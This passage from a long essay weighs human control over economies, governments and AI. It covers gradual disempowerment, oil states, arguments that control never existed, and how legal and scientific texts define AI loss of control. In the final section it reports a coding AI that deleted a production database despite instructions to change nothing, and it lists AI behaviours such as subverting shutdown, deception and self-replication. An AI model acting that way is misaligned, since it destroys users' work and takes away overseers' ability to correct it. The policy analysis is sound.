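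The rich have a similar advantage in Europe. Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, studied about 3,000 policy proposals in 30 countries between 1978 and 2017. On average, 53.7 percent of the poorest fifth agreed with the outcome, compared with 55.1 percent of the middle and 57.1 percent of the richest fifth. Persson and Sundell found no sign that the gap depended on economic inequality, rules on campaign donations, turnout or union membership.

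None of these groups has control in the strict sense, because none reliably gets what it wants. According to Bashir, the American government made a change 47 percent of the time when at least 80 percent of average Americans favoured it, and 52 percent of the time when at least 80 percent of elites did. This is partly because American institutions make it much easier to block a change than to pass one.

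### Policies that governments never propose

Surveys cover policies already under discussion, so they miss the ones that officials dismiss in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) why there may be many such policies. Elected governments need jobs and growth to stay in office, but in a market economy private companies decide whether to invest. A policy that lowers their expected profits may lead them to invest less. Unemployment then rises, and voters blame the government. Officials expect this, so they weaken the policy or never propose it, even if no company has threatened them or hired a lobbyist.

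France came close to testing Lindblom's argument in the early 1980s. François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981, and the Socialists won an absolute majority in the National Assembly. They nationalised large banks and industrial companies and raised the minimum wage and benefits. Investors moved money abroad, the government devalued the franc three times in about 18 months, and in March 1983 it turned to austerity. Lindblom's argument explains only part of what happened. France was also raising demand while its trading partners were in recession, so much of the extra spending went on imports.

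Fear of losing investment doesn't always stop a government. The political scientist David Vogel pointed out that American businesses lost many political fights in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when Congress passed expensive laws on car safety and pollution. Lindblom's mechanism probably narrows the range of policies that governments consider, but still leaves them a good deal of choice. Because the government needs their money, investors have this influence without trying to steer anything.

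### Explicit and implicit influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to everyone a system needs. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. This gives people implicit influence, a pull on the system that comes from its need for their work, money or consent, without anyone intending to steer it. The paper makes six claims:

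1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, are "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. This is not automatic.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through actions such as voting, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human labour and thinking.
3. If the systems come to rely on people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
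4. Where systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make others worse. For example, a company can use its wealth to influence laws, which can make it wealthier.
6. If many systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

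Explicit influence differs from implicit influence in being intentional. Someone who boycotts a coffee company to change how it treats farmers uses explicit influence. Someone who buys coffee because they like it has implicit influence, since the purchase helps determine how much coffee farmers grow. A soldier who refuses an order to fire on a crowd uses explicit influence, but a government that avoids giving the order because soldiers might refuse is responding to implicit influence. Kulveit and colleagues don't always separate the two, and they list consumer choice under both.

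They cite two figures to show how much the American economy needs people. Workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). They describe the workers' share as stable for over a century, but other economists have measured a fall of several points since about 2000. Neither figure measures influence directly, and the spending figure doesn't show how unevenly influence is spread. Someone who spends ten times as much as a neighbour has ten times the influence on what companies produce.

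Their first claim is about history, and the other five build on it. It is vague, because they give no measure of alignment and say that they don't mean these systems are ethical or satisfy people completely. They add that implicit influence is hard to notice because we have never seen a society without it. The nearest thing to a test is to look at states that depend unusually little on their citizens.

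### Oil revenue and democracy

A government funded by oil revenue needs less tax and labor from its citizens than other governments do. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of how governments become less dependent on their people.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil-producing states were 50 percent more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers.

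Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries differ in many ways besides oil, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because few other industries can succeed there. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil in 1938. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They also compared resource-rich countries with others in the same region. They found no general tendency for resources to cause autocracy, and in some tests resource-rich countries became more democratic.

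Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect of oil changed in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit, so oil did less to make governments independent of their citizens. Many governments then nationalised the industry, and from about 1980 oil made a move to democracy less likely. Evidence from oil discoveries, which depend more on geology than on politics, also supports Ross. The economist Kevin Tsui estimated in 2011 that discovering 100 billion barrels of oil, roughly Iraq's original endowment, leaves a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after three decades.

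Oil has probably helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. There is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy when it found a large oilfield in 1969 and has remained one. But most Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens to a democracy that hardly needs its people.

### Needing people without serving them

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Slavery shows how bad life can get even for people who are needed. In 1860, nearly 4 million enslaved people lived in the United States, and the cotton that many of them grew made up more than half of the country's exports. Slaveholders needed them badly, so they used violence, armed patrols and laws against escape to keep them. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue,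 now Haiti, many planters worked people to death and bought new captives to replace them. The colony needed enslaved workers as a group, but each planter could replace any one of them. The enslaved people gained power over the colony only by revolting in 1791, and Haiti became independent in 1804.

When workers are hard to replace, they can gain freedom or lose it. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century and made labour scarce. English workers gradually won higher wages and escaped serfdom, although Parliament tried to hold wages down. In much of eastern Europe, landlords responded to the shortage over the next few centuries by tying peasants to the land. Being needed gives people influence to the extent that they can refuse or leave, so rulers who need them have a reason to stop them from doing either.

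Markets can also stop serving people within months. Between 2 and 3 million people, most of them in the countryside, died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice much faster than rural wages. If the price of rice quadruples and wages rise by half, a day's pay buys only 37.5 percent as much rice as before. Some historians think the harvest was much worse than Sen believed. But the market went on supplying people who could pay, and the authorities arranged cheap food for industrial workers in Calcutta, whom the war effort needed.

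Sen later argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because a government that must win elections has a strong incentive to prevent one. India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's since independence in 1947. If Sen is right, explicit influence can protect people whose work the economy doesn't need.

Qatar is an even clearer case against relying on need alone. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of its population and do most of the work, but they can't vote, and until 2020 most could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Qatari citizens, whose taxes and labour the state needs much less, pay no income tax and receive generous public services. Foreign workers have some implicit influence because employers must offer them more than they could earn at home, but that can still be very little.

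"Fairly aligned" describes rich democracies in recent decades reasonably well, but most earlier societies poorly. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have produced abhorrent outcomes, and argue that systems eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. But slavery lasted more than two centuries in what became the United States.

### What would follow for AI

If people's influence over governments has been mainly implicit, resting on governments' need for their work and taxes, AI could weaken it without taking away any of their rights. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by half the workforce would cost it 40 percent of its revenue while it lasted. If AI later does most of the work and taxes on wages provide only 10 percent of revenue, the same strike would cost it 5 percent. Everyone would still have a vote, but the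 government would have much less to lose by ignoring voters between elections, or by no longer holding fair elections.

This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Losing implicit influence isn't itself a loss of control, since nobody was using it to reach a goal, but it could remove one reason governments respect explicit influence. Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would solve only part of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

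Wiblin objected that if people own the AI systems, the profits will go to people, who will be richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and still missed out on most of the new wealth. Duvenaud also admitted having no decisive argument that people would fail to keep a small share, which might be enough to live on very comfortably. But ownership ensures only that someone controls the AI systems, and a few thousand shareholders could own nearly all of them, leaving the majority with no control.

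Elections may also protect people better than Kulveit and colleagues expect. Rich countries spend about 8 percent of GDP on public pensions, even though most retired people no longer work, and politicians who try to cut pensions risk losing office. This is good evidence that voters can defend people the economy doesn't need, but weaker evidence that they could still do so if the economy needed hardly anyone, because today's workers pay for the pensions, have parents to support and expect to retire themselves.

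## The argument that there was never any control to lose

Retired voters who protect their pensions have some control over public policy, though far less than a grid operator has over frequency. Some writers think that even this claims too much. They argue that people never controlled the large systems they depend on, so AI can't take that control away. The argument has three premises:

1. No person or group chose or foresaw how the great technical and economic systems developed.
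2. What nobody chose or foresaw is not under control.
3. People cannot lose what they do not have.

If the argument is sound, AI cannot cause a loss of control, and lawmakers who want companies to guard against one are wasting their time. Lee states this conclusion outright, while other writers argue for the premises but don't always draw the conclusion.

### Who makes the argument

In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee argues against what he calls digital creationism, the belief that someone deliberately chose every feature of a technology. He borrows the French philosopher Alain's example of fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy the boats that come home, and a badly made boat sinks before anyone can copy it, so "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". Lee thinks software engineers are in the same position. The tools and programming languages they inherit shape a program more than their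 own decisions do, and users determine which programs survive. Using a program also changes the users, who then want something different from it, and Lee compares this to steering a car while the map changes with every turn.

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul reached the darker conclusion that "technique" is autonomous. By technique he meant any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including machines and methods of advertising and administration. He argued that once a more efficient method exists, anyone who refuses it loses to someone who accepts it, so people have no real choice. Zimmerman (2026), writing in the magazine *Palladium*, notes that Ellul compared modern people to the biblical Esau, who sold his birthright for a meal.

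Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec, in *Autopoietic programs in an autopoietic ecology* (2025), build on the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. An autopoietic system keeps reproducing itself through its own operations and responds only to what those operations can register. The University of Cambridge's *Don’t worry about Generative AI. It’s just part of our cyborg-like future* uses the law as an example. Courts sort actions into legal and illegal, so public anger at a ruling doesn't change the ruling, although over time it may change what counts as legal. Watson (2025), in *Observing the Environment of Technology*, treats technology as another such system. If that is right, outsiders can disturb the system but never command it. Chin and colleagues quote Watson and Brezovec describing control as a "fantasy" that is collapsing.

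The boldest version comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the future course of civilisation. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor.

Lee and the Mechanize founders can't both be right about why people lack control. If each step in technology changes which steps are possible next, as Lee argues, nobody can know where technology is going, but the Mechanize founders think they do know. Zimmerman cites the biologist Jerry Coyne's objection to Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants*, an earlier book that compared technology to a living thing. Coyne objected that real evolution depends heavily on chance, so anyone who takes Lee's comparison seriously should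 doubt that the future of AI is already written.

### What people did choose

The first premise is true of history as a whole. Nobody planned the world's dependence on oil, for example. But governments have deliberately redirected some large systems, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, so the premise isn't true of every part of history.

Barnett and colleagues answer such cases by arguing that people can easily restrain a technology that has good substitutes, which is how they explain the limits on nuclear power. The history of CFCs fits this explanation. They think the real test of restraint is a technology with unique capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them.

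But nuclear weapons only partly support this argument. Governments failed to prevent their invention but did a good deal to limit who has them. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and even now only nine do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe what it took to limit their spread: a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It also helped that the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

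Both essays also discuss the 1990s, when the American government limited exports of encryption software and proposed a back door for officials. Barnett and colleagues report that the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan say court rulings and executive action ended it. Both accounts are probably right, since officials had less reason to defend rules that no longer worked. The case is decent evidence that governments struggle to contain something people can copy for free.

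Much of the evidence for a fixed future concerns invention. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that manufacturers still use to smelt aluminium. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 in 2022, and Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to do so first became available around 2020. Many inventions seem to arrive soon after they become possible, but some take much longer. The wheeled suitcase, for example, became common only in the late twentieth century, although nothing about it was difficult.

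Even when an invention is close to inevitable, its use may not be. Italy closed its last nuclear plants in 1990 after a referendum, while France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Both countries had access to the same physics and much the same equipment.

Barnett and colleagues call human cloning a genuine counterexample, but they give it little weight because cloning would take decades to bring any competitive advantage. They expect restraint to fail only where a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Unless they name those technologies in advance, their claim could be impossible to refute, because they could say that any technology people did restrain didn't offer quick or overwhelming enough advantages.

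They also concede that people can delay or hasten a technology. A government that wants 20 more years to prepare for a technology, and gets them, has achieved its goal. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that people can also speed up some technologies relative to others, for example by developing better vaccines before anyone develops easier ways to make a virus.

People's capacity to act together can also change. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit agrees that humanity isn't a well-coordinated agent now, but objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility of it becoming one. CFC regulation offers some precedent. In 1930, when CFCs were new, no institution could have limited a gas worldwide, but by 1990 one was limiting CFCs.

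### Reaching a goal without seeing the whole

The second premise fails more clearly. Nobody chose smallpox or foresaw how the virus would evolve, but people eradicated it. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967, and health workers found cases, traced contacts and vaccinated the people around each case. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign needed a control loop and a good vaccine, but not a theory of how world health would develop. Similarly, grid operators hold the frequency steady on networks that nobody designed as a whole.

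Evolution and control can also coexist. In Alain's example, the sea removed badly made boats, but in nineteenth-century Britain it didn't remove bad shipowners, because an owner could overload an old ship, insure it heavily and profit even if it sank. In 1876 Parliament required ships to carry a load line, a mark on the hull showing how deeply they could be loaded. Owners could at first put the mark where they liked, but from 1890 officials fixed its position. Parliament changed which ships could succeed without designing any itself, which is roughly what Lee recommends when he says that regulators should work through incentives and penalties.

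Watson and Brezovec might call the load line a perturbation. They recommend "attunement", or intervening in ways that fit a system's own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control, since an organisation can control its parts by setting constraints and incentives instead of issuing commands. They think the disagreement is partly about framing, but that the word "control" is worth keeping because without it we couldn't distinguish a system that people can steer towards their goals from one that they can't.

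England's charge for plastic bags shows how a government can control behaviour without commanding it. The government can't make a supermarket care about litter, but supermarkets and their customers respond to prices. In October 2015 the government required large shops to charge 5 pence for each thin plastic bag. The average person had been getting about 140 of these a year from the main supermarkets, and by 2019–20 was getting 4. The government reliably got the reduction it wanted, and did so in the way Luhmann described, by changing a price. It had less control over the total amount of plastic, because shops sold many more thick, reusable bags.

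The example of reusable bags shows that the second premise is partly right. People who can't foresee how a whole system will respond may reach a goal in a way that causes a new problem. They then have to correct that problem too, and their long-run control depends on whether they can keep making corrections.

### Partial control can still be lost

The third premise is indisputable by itself, but the meaning of "control" changes during the argument. The first two premises show at most that nobody has complete control, meaning the power to choose a system's entire course. The conclusion is that people can't lose any control. But people with partial control can still lose it, just as a family without a fortune can still lose its £500 in savings.

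Every defender of the argument leaves people with something to lose:

| Writer | What people cannot do | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | Design the course of technology from above | Nudge it with incentives, penalties and education |
| Ellul | Refuse a more efficient method and still compete | Resist, if enough of them recognise the danger |
| Watson and Brezovec | Command a social system from outside | Perturb it in ways that it can register |
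| Barnett and colleagues | Prevent a technology with overwhelming advantages | Hasten it or delay it |

Ellul explained in a foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society* that he was describing what would happen if people gave up their responsibilities, and that they might still change course. Even so, readers often treat him as a strict determinist.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this whole tradition and asked why so many people believed that technology was out of control, and what in their experience supported the belief, rather than simply endorsing it. One of his answers was reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. For instance, an agency that has built rockets for one mission may look for another mission that needs rockets. Winner also thought that "somnambulism"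 described the modern condition better than determinism, because people sleepwalk into large changes without examining them and later find the results hard to undo. In his reading of *Frankenstein*, the inventor's great failing is to abandon his creature instead of taking responsibility for it.

Winner's explanation matters because unused control can look exactly like a lack of control. In 2008, for example, the Fed already had the power to set sounder mortgage standards. People who haven't been paying attention to a system can start to, but this helps only if they can still act.

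Lee ends his essay by allowing that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. Suppose, then, that two tankers are at sea. One has a rudder that takes ten minutes to have any effect, and the other has lost its rudder. Neither crew chose the winds or can foresee the whole voyage, so the second premise would count both ships as out of control. Now suppose that each crew sees a rock 10 km ahead and must move 1 km sideways to clear it. At 20 km an hour, the first ship travels 3.3 km before it turns. If it then turns by 10 degrees, it moves about 0.18 km sideways for every kilometre forward. By the time it reaches the rock, it has moved

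0.18 × (10 − 3.3) = 1.2 km

and it passes safely. The other ship hits the rock. If a storm tore off the first ship's rudder, its crew would lose something important, even though their steering had always been slow.

A crew can also lose control if the rudder works as well as before but the ship has become too fast. At 40 km an hour, the ship travels 6.7 km before it turns, so it moves only 0.18 × (10 − 6.7) = 0.6 km sideways and hits the rock.

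### A kind machine that nobody can change

Someone might accept all this and still ask why partial control is worth keeping if people can live well without it. Suppose an automatic system supplies a town with food, heat and medicine better than any government ever did, and nobody can alter it or switch it off. The residents are content, but they have no control over their supplies, because good supplies would arrive whatever they did.

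The lack of control starts to matter when the residents want something else. If they decide to let their river run free instead of damming it for power, they have no way to do it. The people who built the system lost control of it when they locked it. Their grandchildren never had any control to lose, but that is a reason for them to object to the arrangement rather than accept it.

The case is harder if the system gives residents whatever they ask for. The residents would control the river under Chin and colleagues' definition, because they could ask for the dam to come down. But they would depend entirely on the system continuing to grant their requests, and they could not correct the system if it stopped.

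### Whether societies will cope again

People have managed with partial control for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a reason for qualified confidence about AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", so they don't mean that AI will have minor effects. They also reject the determinism of the Mechanize founders. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe a long chain between a new ability and its effect on society:

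1. Developers improve what AI models can do.
2. Companies turn those abilities into products.
3. Users learn how to work with the products.
4. Organisations and laws change to make full use of them.

Every stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Narayanan, in his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, which share the essay's title, expects the transformative effects to take decades. The guide cites evidence of slow uptake. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. About 12 percent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. These figures are old for a fast-moving field, and they describe users who could adopt AI at their own pace.

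Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that attackers don't need to wait for organisations to adapt, but they argue that societies can absorb this kind of shock too. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded with faster repairs, safer browsers and rewards for people who reported flaws. Automated tools, freely available for years, find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default. Many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and their plan to strengthen them relies on patient policymaking, which they admit the American government does badly.

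The record of coping is also shorter than it looks. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 general-purpose technologies from the domestication of plants onwards. If each had the same independent chance p of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance that none of them did would be (1 − p)²⁴, which is still 5 percent when p is about 12 percent. So even if none did, that record can't rule out a risk of roughly one in eight for the next technology. The evidence is weaker still because nobody would be around to record some of the worst outcomes, and because "society coped" can describe events that caused great suffering. Britain survived the Irish famine of the 1840s, for example, in which about a million people in Ireland died.

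The calculation also assumes that AI belongs with the other 24, and critics dispute this. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is a break from earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI eventually substitutes for people in much of what they do, even if the change takes decades.

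The opposite inference from the same history is that partial control worked only because the systems needed people and moved at human speed. Both conditions need some qualification, because power grids and stock exchanges already act much faster than people can, and people control them by writing the rules beforehand. Control therefore depends on whether a system's behaviour changes faster than people can revise its rules. The faster tanker has the same problem. Rules that fall behind are a serious worry even without advanced AI, as NERC's slow rule-making shows.

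Slavery shows that being needed protects people less reliably than speed does, but the argument about gradual disempowerment is a good reason not to give up that protection lightly. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, points out that people whose governments don't need their work would have to rely on the kindness of rulers, or on the power of a population that produces nothing of economic value.

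### Evidence that would favour each view

Slow adoption over the next few years would not settle the matter, because both sides can explain it. Better evidence would come from cases where they expect different things:

| Question | Evidence that societies will cope | Evidence that the old conditions have gone |
|---|---|---|
| How fast do essential services hand decisions to AI? | Over years, with trials and pauses | Within months, because rivals already have |
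| Can people correct a harmful system? | They change the rules before the system changes again | Each new rule is out of date when it takes effect |
| Who gains more from new abilities? | Defenders, including small hospitals and schools | Attackers, repeatedly |
| What happens when people stop contributing work? | They keep their income and political power | They lose both, even where they can still vote |

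Some of these tests are possible now. A hospital could switch off its AI tools for a day and see whether the staff can still treat patients. If they can, that would be modest evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The evidence would be stronger if the hospital had relied on the tools for years and had not warned the staff.

The two sides come closest to a shared test on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. They still doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as the time an organisation needs to change its procedures. If AI began to improve itself but hospitals, courts and armies still took years to adopt each new version, that would strongly support their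 view. If those institutions handed over their decisions within months, the long chain of stages that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would have given people very little time to act.

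## Definitions of AI loss of control, tested on past failures

Lawmakers have to act before they know how quickly hospitals, courts and armies will hand their decisions to AI, and several have already written loss of control into codes and bills. How well those rules work will depend partly on how they define loss of control. Regulators would spend their time on ordinary mishaps if the definition were very broad, and could miss cases that matter if it were very narrow. One way to check a definition is to apply it to older systems whose failures people already understand.

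### The official wordings

Two influential definitions of loss of control come from international groups of scientists. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Its glossary instead sets the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control". The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), applies the glossary's condition to systems operating "outside of human control".

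The two conditions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a country could retake control of its payments system only by closing it for a month. The path is clear but extremely costly, so the country has lost control by the cost condition but not by the path condition. Now suppose engineers face a fault they don't understand, but which will turn out to take an hour to fix. They have no clear path to regaining control, so they have lost it by the path condition, even though regaining it will not be costly.

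The documents also differ in scope. The Safety Report's chapter covers only active loss of control, in which AI undermines human control. It excludes passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. The Singapore Consensus covers both, including gradual changes that give AI more economic, cultural and governmental influence.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) concerns "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no condition about recovery. The full definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* reproduces, adds possible causes such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking. The word "or" is ambiguous. Someone who has "lost the ability to read or write" has usually lost both, so the Code could mean that people must lose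 all three abilities. It makes more sense to count the loss of any one, since people who can't shut down a model have a serious problem even if it usually follows their directions.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and chaired one of the EU Code's working groups. Because the three documents are not independent, their agreement is only weak evidence that the field has settled on a definition.

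The longest definition is in a bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. An AI system is in a "loss-of-control scenario" if it does any of seven things:

1. It behaves contrary to its instructions or programming.
2. It deviates from rules that its designers or operators set.
3. It alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation.
4. It operates beyond the scope they intended.
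5. It pursues goals that differ from the ones they intended.
6. It subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms.
7. It "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last item mentions harm. A chatbot that replies in French after its operator told it to use English meets the first condition, just as an AI that disables its own off switch meets the sixth. The definition's practical effect would be smaller than these examples suggest, because it mainly determines what government testers would look for. The bill would require developers of the largest models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing, and would fine those that refuse at least $1 million a day.

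### Which of these are law

The EU Code is voluntary. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the rules behind it, which took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce those rules was due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

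Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the American bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Almost a year later they were still pressing for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By the end of September 2026, senators' talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

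Other American texts use the term without defining it. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, covers loss of control of a model only where it causes death or bodily injury. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident without that limit. It is more precise about catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading control" and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If either text came before a court, judges might have to decide what loss of control means.

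### Apollo Research's scale

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, point out that the official definitions cover very different events. In one case, a coding AI deleted an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. The EU Code's definition might apply because the user could not reliably direct the AI, but the Safety Report's would not, because control was easy to regain. Stix and colleagues favour a narrower reading of the Code because it treats loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one with a significant effect on the EU market that can spread at scale.

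They also looked for a usable definition in industries with long experience of safety, but found that "loss of control" had several meanings even within a single industry.

| Industry | What "loss of control" can mean |
|---|---|
| Aviation and space | An aircraft leaves its intended flight path, a remote pilot can't command a drone, or a collision leaves a space station uncontrollable |
| Nuclear power | A chain reaction leads to an explosion, as at Chernobyl, or someone loses a licensed radioactive source |
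| Defence | An enemy gains control of a weapon, information goes missing, or something interferes with command and control |

Stix and colleagues concluded that these meanings are too varied to help much with AI, and that no other industry has had to deal with a system that is itself an agent driving the loss of control. They are right about agents, but they may have dismissed the existing meanings too quickly. The meanings vary because each specifies who should control what. For example, a pilot should keep an aircraft on its path, and a power station's operators should know where its fuel is. The AI definitions refer only to "humans" or "anyone", and mostly leave open what those people should be able to achieve.

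Their own approach was to sort the disasters that other researchers had imagined. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. They placed these on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a scenario harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop both the AI and any damage it has set in motion. This doesn't include repairing the damage afterwards, and they compare it to stopping a row of dominoes halfway without standing the fallen ones up again.

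| Category | Description | Approximate cost | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | Under $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between the other two | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximum and permanent harm, such as human extinction | About $550 trillion | 4 |

Stix and colleagues treat only the bounded and strict categories as loss of control. They took the lower boundary from a 2011 American government assessment of national risks, which used a threshold of $1 billion for cyberattacks on data, and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so the boundary is partly a matter of choice.

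They convert costs to scores with a logarithmic formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1.4 billion scores 62, and each tenfold increase adds about 7 points. But the same cost determines the score on both axes, so every scenario gets the same score for severity as for persistence. Suppose one failure costs $100 million an hour and lasts 16 hours, while another costs $200,000 an hour and lasts 11 months. Both cost about $1.6 billion and score 62 on both axes, although the short failure needs an emergency response and the long one needs gradual repairs.

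The flash crash of 2010 shows how far severity and persistence can diverge. It briefly took about $1 trillion off the value of American shares, a loss that would score 81, but prices recovered most of it within half an hour. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and that the two axes don't always match. Their categories are still useful, but a government that adopted them would need to measure persistence separately.

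### The same words without the AI

The word "AI" can make it hard to see how much a definition covers. We can check by replacing "AI system" or "model" with "system" in each definition and applying it to four cases: the Iberian blackout of 2025, the flash crash, sterling's exit from the exchange rate mechanism in 1992, and the world's supply chains on an ordinary day. Under a good definition, at least some of the failures should count as loss of control, but the ordinary day should not.

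The verdicts depend on what control means. In the table it means the ability to set goals and reliably reach them, and losing any one of the EU Code's three abilities counts as losing control. The last row comes from STAMP, a safety engineering method that already applies to systems of every kind. In STAMP, people have lost control when a system leaves its safety constraints, which are the limits its controller should keep it within.

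| Definition | Blackout | Flash crash | Sterling | Supply chains on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report: outside anyone's control, and extremely costly or impossible to regain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus: outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| EU Code: losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down | Yes | No | Yes | No |
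| Senate bill: any of seven kinds of behaviour | Yes | Probably | Yes | Not as a whole, but parts of them every day |
| STAMP: outside the safety constraints | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the pound's floor counts as a constraint | No |

In the blackout, Spain's operators lost control of the grid but knew how to restore it, and did so within a day. Definitions that depend on whether control can be recovered therefore exclude the blackout, even though it cut power to two countries. The EU Code includes it because the operators could no longer direct the grid, and the Senate bill includes it because some generators broke the rules on when to disconnect.

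Nobody could direct share prices before the flash crash, so nobody lost that ability during it. The exchange could still halt trading, and doing so was enough to start the recovery. The Senate bill's definition probably covers the crash, because the exchanges never intended shares in large companies to trade for a penny.

The two conditions about recovery may give different results for sterling. Britain could have kept defending the pound, but only at extreme cost, so this was a loss of control by the Safety Report's wording. It is unclear whether it also meets the Singapore Consensus's condition that there be no clear path to regaining control, because Britain had a fairly clear path that might not have worked.

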